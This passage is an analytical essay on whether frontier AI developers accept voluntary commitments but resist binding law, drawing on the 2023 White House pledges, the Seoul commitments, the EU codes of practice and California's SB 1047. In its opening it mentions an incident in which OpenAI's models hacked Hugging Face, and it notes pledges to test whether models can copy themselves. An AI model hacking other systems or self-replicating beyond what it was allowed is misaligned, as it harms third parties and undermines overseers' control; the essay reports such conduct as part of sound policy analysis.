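# Voluntary versus binding obligations in AI developers' policy positions

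## What is the claim, and what makes an obligation binding?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have taken on several duties that no law required. They made promises to the White House and at a summit in Seoul about testing their models for dangerous abilities. Most of them also published a safety framework, which sets out how a developer will assess and limit the most serious risks of its models. During the same period, they or their trade associations contested laws on harm that AI products were already causing.

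The safety frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from an AI model. Several US state laws set the threshold at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The contested laws deal with present harm, which AI products already do to identifiable people, such as injury to young chatbot users, sexual deepfakes, and discrimination. The two categories sometimes overlap. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the victim was identifiable. But the incident also set off the 2026 push for frontier AI safety, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

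The obvious reason for a company to volunteer for duties about catastrophe but fight duties about present harm is that rules on present harm affect products that earn money today, while rules on catastrophe concern events that may never happen. A developer can therefore be earnest about catastrophe without giving up much revenue. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the related argument that AI executives talk up future dangers so that current ones look small, whereas the tobacco industry answered unwelcome findings by asking for more research. The evidence is mostly timing. In early 2023 European politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes while they negotiated the EU's AI Act. By September the President of the European Commission was repeating the executives' language about extinction and, moments later, praising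 the voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the United States.

That sequence fits a strategy of distraction, but it would also fit executives who believed what they were saying, and Kayser-Bril produces no document that shows intent. The argument is also about what executives talk about, not which laws they would accept. That developers would tolerate a binding law that dealt only with catastrophe is a further hypothesis, which Kayser-Bril does not assert.

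The rival explanation is that developers' positions depend on whether an obligation is binding, and hardly at all on the type of harm it addresses. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a developer may decline to make or later withdraw without legal penalty. A binding obligation is a duty that the law imposes, with a penalty or a right to sue if the developer breaks it. On this view, developers accept commitments they can later drop and resist obligations that someone else can enforce.

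This argument is older than the safety frameworks. Wagner (2018) made it about AI ethics in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, when companies and governments were treating ethics as the soft alternative to regulation. Wagner's main example is the European Commission's plan to derive ethics guidelines for AI from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter was already law, so the plan turned legal rights into voluntary guidelines, which the Commission would make binding only if companies ignored them often enough.

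Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, extend the argument to frontier developers. A developer presents its tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to support a promise of the form "if the model can do this, we will add that safeguard", but tells legislators that the science of testing is too young to write into law. More research follows, some of it with industry money, and makes the voluntary promises more credible. Yew and Judge quote both OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2024 calling the science of evaluation "nascent", which Anthropic gave as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, makes the argument more bluntly, writing that the leading companies want regulation "until someone tries to regulate them". Yew and Judge say that a safety practice can work as protection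 and still serve to ward off regulation. That seems right, but it means their examples show what the practices can do for a developer and leave open why the developer adopted them. The examples include privacy and fairness techniques as well as frontier safety, so the argument covers both present and catastrophic harms.

### Why the pattern cannot decide

The frameworks that AI developers welcome are voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, while the laws they oppose are binding rules on present harm. Either the type of obligation or the type of harm could explain the different responses, so the contrast can seem to support whichever explanation one already holds. Separating the two explanations requires cases in which only one of these factors changes.

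| | Voluntary commitment | Binding obligation |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic risk** | Harm type predicts acceptance; bindingness predicts acceptance | Harm type predicts acceptance; bindingness predicts resistance |
| **Present harm** | Harm type predicts resistance; bindingness predicts acceptance | Harm type predicts resistance; bindingness predicts resistance |

The original pattern fills the top-left and bottom-right cells, where the predictions agree, so only the other two can help distinguish the explanations. Acceptance in the bottom-left cell counts only mildly against the harm-type explanation, because signing a pledge demands little. A developer that disliked every rule on present harm might still sign a promise about deepfakes for a good headline. A flat refusal of such a pledge, though, would count strongly for the harm-type explanation. Binding law on catastrophic risk, the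 top-right cell, is the better test because supporting it requires some sacrifice.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk that most major developers opposed, comes close to a controlled comparison of voluntary and binding obligations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), its supporters argued that it merely formalised voluntary commitments that most developers had already made. If they were right, the bill addressed roughly the same harm with roughly the same requirements as the commitments, and only the legal force changed. Opponents disputed this, and the bill had features that no pledge had.

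Both explanations could also be partly true. Developers might object to enforceable rules in general and object more when the rules cover products on sale. Neither off-diagonal cell would then clearly support one explanation over the other, and one would have to estimate the size of each effect.

Acceptance and resistance are also hard to measure, because they must be inferred from what companies do, and companies can express a position in several ways. A developer can file a registered position, the stance that a company or trade association formally takes on a bill. It can also stay quiet while its association objects. Lovely found that during the fight over SB 1047, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, although the three took different public positions of their own. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a compilation of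 developers' public positions, adds its author's impression that the companies are more hostile to regulation in private. If so, the public record makes them look more favorable to regulation than they are, and open support for a bill is weaker evidence of a company's views than open opposition.

### The same duty at different strengths

The claim that developers resist binding obligations runs into difficulty if bindingness is treated as a yes-or-no matter. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluations that a model must go through before deployment. A company that resisted every binding rule would not ask for these. But mandatory rules range from a duty to publish a document to a regulator's power to stop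 a product, so a more careful version of the claim would say that developers put up with weakly binding rules and resist strongly binding ones. *AI companies' policy advocacy* describes roughly this pattern as of September 2025: every US frontier developer opposed strong regulation to some degree, and they split over weak regulation. The compilation leaves out rules on present harms, which its author assumes companies oppose but does not track, so it can't be used to test the explanation based on type of harm.

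Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a test from political theory that is useful for judging how binding an obligation is. Accountability needs three things: information, so that outsiders can see what the developer did; debate, so that a competent body can make the developer justify it; and judgement, so that the body can impose consequences. For example, a developer may have a duty to test a model before release to see whether it would help somebody make a biological weapon. That duty becomes more binding as each of the three is added.

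The weakest form is a pledge to run the test. The 2023 White House commitments included one, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list biological threats among the risks that signatories promised to probe. Nobody could penalise a company for skipping the work, and the White House set up no mechanism to monitor it. When Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories on public evidence up to the end of 2024, the average was 53%. Some companies may have done work they didn't report, since they had mostly not promised to publish proof, but outsiders can't tell unreported work from work that was never done. In September 2026, six companies signed the newest pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that no enforcement mechanism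 came with it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, broadly welcomes it, but as a voluntary path to self-regulation and not as a legal obligation.

A published safety framework is more exact. The developer states in advance which result of the biological test would trigger which safeguard; Anthropic's framework has levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Outsiders can compare the developer's conduct with the framework, but they can't do much about a mismatch, and the developer can change the thresholds. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* calls such frameworks "voluntary and unenforceable".

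A published promise can, however, acquire some legal force without any new statute. US consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive the public, so the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could pursue a developer that advertised a biological test it never ran. Such a case could examine statements like those reported in Miller (2024), *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, in which developers said they were working to fulfil their White House commitments while former employees and board members took warnings to lawmakers. Because the offence would be the false statement, a developer that promised nothing would not be liable, and companies have a reason to make their promises vague. Enforcement also depends on an agency's willingness to act. Duball observes that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI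 did not include the Federal Trade Commission.

The next step up is a statute that requires the developer to publish a framework and follow it, as California's SB 53 does. Skipping a biological test promised in the framework then breaks the law, even if nobody was deceived. But the developer still writes the framework, so it can openly set a very high threshold for how much help with a weapon counts as worrying, and release the model while complying with the statute.

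A compliance audit adds an auditor, who checks whether the developer followed its own framework and met its disclosure duties. This includes checking whether the biological test was run on the right version of the model and whether the result led to the safeguards that the framework prescribes. The auditor has no mandate to say that the test was too easy. Google's 2026 proposal for federal rules calls for this kind of audit. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), established audit firms would visit annually and would at first concentrate on whether a company had followed its stated process.

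In an independent evaluation, outsiders run their own tests to judge how dangerous the model is, a question the auditor may not ask, and they do not rely on the developer's framework. Much then depends on who picks and pays the evaluators. Yew and Judge compare the arrangement with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated. Pielemeier and colleagues find that Anthropic's proposals, which include assigning assessors at random, go furthest in trying to prevent such conflicts of interest. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, nonetheless asks whether Anthropic's approach to allowing such evaluations will create meaningful oversight. The worry is fair wherever access is at the developer's discretion, because the developer can then withdraw it.

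Even a fully independent evaluator only reports how much help the model gives. Under a government-set standard, a public body decides how much is too much, but industry may still help write the rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a European standards committee drafts the technical standards, its members come largely from industry, and the Commission may write its own binding specifications only if that process fails. A statute can therefore be fully binding while the regulated companies supply much of its content. Government involvement also doesn't guarantee that the rules are public. The main developers met officials at the White House in August 2026 to settle how Washington would handle frontier models, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the resulting rulebook was not released.

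The strongest form is a release veto, a public body's power to block or delay the release of a model. If a model does badly on the biological test, the body can stop its release even if the developer objects. Medicine has long had something similar. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices as strong on accountability, partly because the agency can withdraw a device's authorisation. Among the developers' own proposals, Anthropic's and Google's both put a check before release. Anthropic's includes an agency that could block a release, while Google's would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision.

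The penalty for breaking one's word grows from the pledge to the statute, and the share of the judgement that belongs to somebody else grows from the audit upwards. One can increase without the other, because an outside check can be voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the signatories of the Joint Commitment agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. No law obliges them to do so. An audit that a developer has agreed to is therefore no stronger than a pledge, and the order of the steps holds only where a statute backs the audit and everything above it.

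If bindingness is a matter of degree, the bindingness explanation predicts that each developer should accept obligations up to some limit and resist more binding ones, and that this limit should be about the same for catastrophic risk as for present harm. The harm-type explanation predicts a much higher limit for catastrophic risk. The record could refute the bindingness explanation. For example, a developer that asked for a release veto but fought a law that required only disclosure would fit neither the simple nor the graded version of it.

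### Liability and preemption

Liability, a developer's legal duty to pay for harm that its model caused, doesn't belong on the scale because it binds after harm occurs and prescribes no procedure. A developer that never tested for biological misuse owes nothing for that omission until somebody is hurt, and then may owe a great deal. Liability already exists, so developers have always been subject to some law, even where every AI-specific rule was voluntary. According to an analysis in Lawfare, under ordinary negligence law a company owes a duty of care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, which gives frontier developers considerable legal exposure. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing.

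Procedure and liability influence each other. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that voluntary commitments can matter when a court decides whether a company was negligent. If most of the industry has pledged to test for biological misuse, a plaintiff can argue that a careful developer would have tested for it, so a pledge that seemed to have no consequences when the company signed it can later help establish its liability.

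A policy can trade oversight before harm for liability after it, or the reverse. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic asked California to drop most enforcement before harm and let developers design their own safety plans. In return, a developer whose plan fell short of best practice would share liability if the shortfall materially contributed to a catastrophe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes roughly the reverse, with protection from tort suits for developers who opt in to private oversight. A company could therefore prefer a law that requires a demanding audit but shields it from lawsuits to one that requires only light disclosure but lets victims sue. That preference would seem perverse to anyone who ranked the two laws only by their procedural requirements.

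Because of preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same matter, a developer can support a binding obligation that would leave it less bound. For example, if a state requires an independent evaluation for biological risk, a developer might back a federal law that requires only a published framework and displaces the state's requirement. In September 2025, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy*, frontier developers other than Anthropic favoured preemption even without an adequate federal framework to replace the state laws. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic's later position is to oppose preemption unless the federal law meets or exceeds the standards in Anthropic's own proposal. Support for a mandatory federal rule therefore counts against the bindingness explanation only if the rule would bind the developer more tightly than the state laws it replaces.

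## Do developers accept voluntary obligations whatever the harm?

If developers accept any voluntary obligation, they should sign promises about deepfakes as readily as promises about biological weapons. The table lists which frontier developers signed each of six sets of promises that governments asked AI companies to make between July 2023 and September 2026.

| Promises | Subject | Signed | Did not sign |
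|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Catastrophic risk and present harm | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Mainly catastrophic risk | All six | None |
| White House commitments on sexual-abuse imagery, 2024 | Present harm | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Google, Meta, xAI |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2025 | Catastrophic risk, copyright, documentation | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; xAI for the safety chapter only | Meta |
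| EU code on labelling AI content, 2026 | Present harm | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI's position unclear |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, 2026 | Mainly catastrophic risk | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft |

Meta publicly rejected the EU's general-purpose code, but other absences in the table may only mean that the company wasn't invited to sign. Governments publish which companies signed, but not which ones they asked.

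### Promises about catastrophic risk

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The longest concerned red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm they can make it do. The companies promised to examine whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, helps with cyberattacks, or can copy itself. They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

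The 2023 commitments were easy to sign. Where they concerned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so at first they required little of the products the companies were already selling. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version specified how much testing was enough. The companies did state that they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but it was easy to accept the prospect of binding law when no such law was close.

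The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

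On paper, signatories promise to give up a product if the model crosses certain thresholds, which is a substantial voluntary commitment. But each company sets its own thresholds, can change them, and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. All six frontier developers signed, including xAI. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

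All six frontier developers then published their frameworks. Twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by December 2025 had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu among the companies that had signed without publishing one.

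The Joint Commitment of September 2026 continued the pattern. Its signatories promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and to stop them from hacking other systems, with a board-level committee to review progress. Duball quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling it "a start". Microsoft did not sign, but nearly every frontier developer makes voluntary promises on catastrophic risk, which is close to what both explanations predict.

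### Promises about present harm

The 2023 commitments also covered present harm. The companies promised to develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images, and tools to let people check whether content came from their systems. They also promised to include bias and discrimination in their red-teaming and public reports, and to research bias, privacy and protecting children. These duties were weak because a company had only to report a risk such as bias, not eliminate it, as Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Meta, Others to Unveil AI Safeguards Amid Biden Push* pointed out.

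These signatures are also hard to use as evidence because a company could not sign the part about biological weapons without signing the part about bias. Its signature therefore doesn't show whether it would have accepted a pledge on bias alone. The Seoul text has the same problem, since its preamble repeats the promises on labelling and societal risks before it turns to severe risks.

The commitments of September 2024 are more useful here because they dealt with a single present harm: sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, including images made with AI. The White House (2024) announced that Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI would source their training data responsibly, test their models repeatedly for such output, and remove nude images from training data. The last promise was heavily qualified, since the companies would remove the images only "when appropriate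 and depending on the purpose of the model" (ABC News, *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery*).

Google and Meta appear further down the same announcement, in a list of what companies had done since May. Google had updated its search engine to combat such images. Meta had continued to ban advertising for apps that create them and had removed about 63,000 Instagram accounts used to attempt financial sextortion. The announcement does not mention xAI. Wang and colleagues treat the arrangement as an improvement on 2023 because it gave companies such as Meta and Microsoft different obligations to suit their platforms. This overstates Meta's obligations, because the announcement uses the word "commit" for Snap and the payment service Cash App, while its entry for Meta describes measures already taken.

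Three of the six frontier developers did not join a weak promise on a harm that almost nobody defends, only four months after all six had signed at Seoul. This supports the harm-type explanation only slightly, because Google and Meta had both signed the watermarking and child-protection promises a year earlier, and the White House mentioned that "numerous companies" had adopted separate principles against child abuse imagery, drawn up by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. A company could be absent from the White House list and still have made promises on the subject elsewhere.

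### Did the companies keep their promises?

A signature is weak evidence of acceptance if the company then ignores what it signed. Wang and colleagues tested whether companies had followed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched for evidence in material the 16 signatories had published themselves. For instance, a company that promised to protect its model weights earned one point for evidence of a program to detect insider threats and another for evidence that it limited which staff could access the weights. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

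OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta at 67% each. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better fit how the first group already did business.

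The table sets the averages for all 16 signatories beside those for the five frontier developers among them, calculated from the published company scores.

| Commitment | All 16 signatories | Five frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 80% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 73% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 80% |
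| Security of model weights | 23% | 47% |

The companies did worst on the security of model weights, whichever of the two averages Wang and colleagues give is used. The averages are 17% and 23%, and the difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets zero in one count and full marks in the other. Companies have a decent reason to keep quiet about their security, so some of the zeros may reflect discretion. The results on sharing information with the government are harder to excuse. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies that red-teamed for every risk on the list.

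Developers don't score better on their promises about catastrophic risk than on those about present harm, as one would expect them to if they cared about the former and merely put up with the latter. Among the frontier developers, scores for red-teaming and research on societal risks are about level, while watermarking scores highest and weight security lowest.

I would be wrong to read much into the high marks for present harm, however.

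The 92% for watermarking includes companies that passed by default because they make no audio or image models. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for modest steps. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

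The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 published their models' capabilities, but they had strong commercial reasons to do that anyway. Companies have been less consistent in keeping less convenient promises. At the UK's Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. *New voluntary commitments*, a commentary on the Seoul text, complained that almost nobody looked at what the safety frameworks contained or whether companies were following them.

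The frontier developers did much of what they had promised, and considerably more than the other signatories, even though they faced no penalty for failing to. This counts against the view that the promises were only for show. The bindingness explanation, which holds that developers accept voluntary promises because they can break them without penalty, would predict poor compliance. But the developers' record also suggests that companies sign what they already do or plan to do. In that case, their signatures are weak evidence of how they would respond to a promise that required a real change, and a refusal is more informative.

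### A voluntary code attached to binding duties

Meta's refusal to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the clearest case of a developer rejecting voluntary obligations. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a category that overlaps heavily with catastrophic risk.

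Signing the EU code of practice is optional, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta declined, so "forcing" is too strong, but the Commission had certainly made refusing less attractive.

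Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, but Meta signed none of it. According to Kroet (2025), Meta objected that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was going in the wrong direction. These are complaints about European regulation in general more than about any particular chapter. If copyright had been the only obstacle, Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

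Neither explanation accounts for this well. The simple bindingness explanation does not predict that Meta would turn down a voluntary code, and the harm-type explanation does not predict that it would turn down a chapter on the kind of risk it had made promises about at Seoul. A defender of the bindingness explanation could reply that the code was never voluntary in the way a White House pledge was, because a signatory tells a regulator that can fine it which standard to use. But if the code counts as binding, four other frontier developers accepted a binding instrument in full.

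The AI Act imposes the same duties on companies whether or not they sign the code, so a developer chooses only how to prove that it complies. Most signed, preferring the route that the Commission had already approved. Their signatures therefore do not seem to be evidence that they would have welcomed the duties themselves.

xAI's choice looks at first like a plain effect of harm type. It signed the safety chapter and left out transparency and copyright, for which it must demonstrate compliance in some other way. Bindingness can't explain the split, because all three chapters have the same legal standing. Something in their content must have made the difference, but that need not have been the type of harm. The transparency chapter centres on a form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter does protect identifiable people, the writers and artists whose work developers use for training,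 but it also affects what data a developer can use, and a company might object to that whatever it thought about present harm. The safety chapter, meanwhile, covered ground that xAI had already accepted at Seoul. No other frontier developer divided the code in this way.

A second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, including deepfakes, provides a better comparison. It works in much the same way, in that signing is optional but the AI Act makes the labelling itself compulsory. The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. The Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as examples of companies that signed, so xAI's absence from the list doesn't show that it didn't sign.

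Meta therefore refused a code that dealt partly with catastrophic risk and, a year later, accepted one on a present harm. This is the opposite of what the harm-type explanation predicts. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of public policy for Europe, presented the decision as a continuation of the labelling policy the company had announced in February 2024. Signing a code that matches existing practice requires little change, which explains Meta's choice better than either the type of harm or the code's legal force. Timing may also have contributed, since by July 2026 enforcement was only weeks away.

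The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit is small for this job, with 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

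In September 2026, with the Commission's enforcement powers in force, its list of signatories still included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for the whole code and xAI for the safety chapter. Withdrawing would have gained them little, because the Commission can fine companies for breaching the same duties even if they never signed.

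## Did developers oppose binding rules on catastrophic risk? The case of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the main evidence for the claim that developers oppose any binding rule. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 to require developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risk. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed an amended version 49 to 15 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Most of the large developers opposed the bill, months after promising in Seoul to do much of what it required. But it also included duties that no developer had promised to take on, so the opposition could have had several causes.

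### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations if that computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on extra data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In a July 2024 interview, Wiener said that models this large didn't exist yet but soon would (Connecticut Public, *Calif. bill would take steps to ensure AI models won't cause catastrophic events*, 2024).

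SB 1047 was about "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as any other harm of similar gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

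Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. Each year a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance, and from 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to California's Attorney General. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train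 a covered model.

SB 1047 would have let developers choose their own tests and safeguards but required them to take "reasonable care". To decide whether a developer had done so, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. A company could therefore have lost in court even if it had followed its protocol, because the protocol itself was too weak. Auditors would have had to check compliance with all of these duties, including reasonable care, which goes beyond a normal compliance audit. No public body would have had to approve a model before release, but the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a developer before any harm occurred.

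Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model just above the threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $10 million, plus damages.

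### How the August amendments weakened it

The final bill was milder than the one developers had first seen. The version that the trade association SIIA (2024) opposed on 8 May required a developer to determine that a model was safe before starting to train it. The June version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed, had dropped that requirement but was still stricter than the final text.

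| | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division reviews certifications and accredits auditors | No division; an existing agency issues guidance and rules for auditors |
| Audit | An accredited auditor's certificate before release, from 2028 | An annual audit, from 2026 |
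| Fines on developers | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Could include deleting the model | No mention of deletion |
| Prices | Developers must publish a uniform price list | No requirement |

The legislature also removed the threat of a perjury charge for false statements to the state. Only the audit requirement became stricter in any way, because it would have started two years sooner, but a developer no longer needed a certificate before releasing a model. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This slightly overstates the change, because the bill still covered imminent threats and injunctions.

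### Where each developer stood

OpenAI (2024) declared its opposition to the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, after the amendments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and American competitiveness, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon also listed subjects on which states could usefully legislate, including bias in hiring and deepfakes. OpenAI was therefore opposing a state law on catastrophic risk while inviting state laws on present harms, the reverse of what the harm-type explanation predicts. But inviting such laws in a letter about a different bill did not commit OpenAI to supporting any, so the invitation deserves little weight without evidence of how OpenAI treated actual bills on present harms.

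Google registered an "oppose unless amended" position on SB 1047. *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (The Markup, 2024) quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter, and The Markup counts the company among the bill's opponents.

Meta's registered position, "concerns", understates how strongly it criticized the bill in a letter to Wiener on 25 June. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations" on companies that release their models openly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

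Anthropic took two positions. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) registered "support if amended", promising support only if the legislature made all of a long list of changes. On 21 August Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic (2024) now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this", and it judged compliance feasible for companies like itself. Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign, and the letter was not an endorsement, but Silicon Republic was wrong to list Anthropic among the bill's opponents the next day.

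Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the bill. In a late August post on X, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, he called it "a tough call" and wrote that California should probably pass it, citing his more than 20 years of advocating AI regulation. The post was personal rather than an xAI filing, but Musk controls the company and was endorsing the final, binding text.

Some employees of the opposing companies also disagreed with their employers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on 9 September that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement of support. They thought the companies could feasibly test their most powerful models for severe risks. The signatories were a small part of the workforce, and some had already left, so their statement is better evidence of whether the tests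 were practical than of what the companies wanted. Smaller AI developers, including Imbue and Magic, also backed the bill, according to the sponsors' list in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

The trade associations were more hostile than most of their members. LexisNexis cites a state Senate analysis in which opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against the bill and told legislators in its late-August *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it.

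### Had the developers already promised this?

Wiener answered OpenAI's letter the same day. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), he said that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill" and that the bill only asked large laboratories "to do what they've already committed to doing". If he was right, the developers were objecting to being legally bound by their own promises, and this is the best evidence that they opposed the bill because it was binding.

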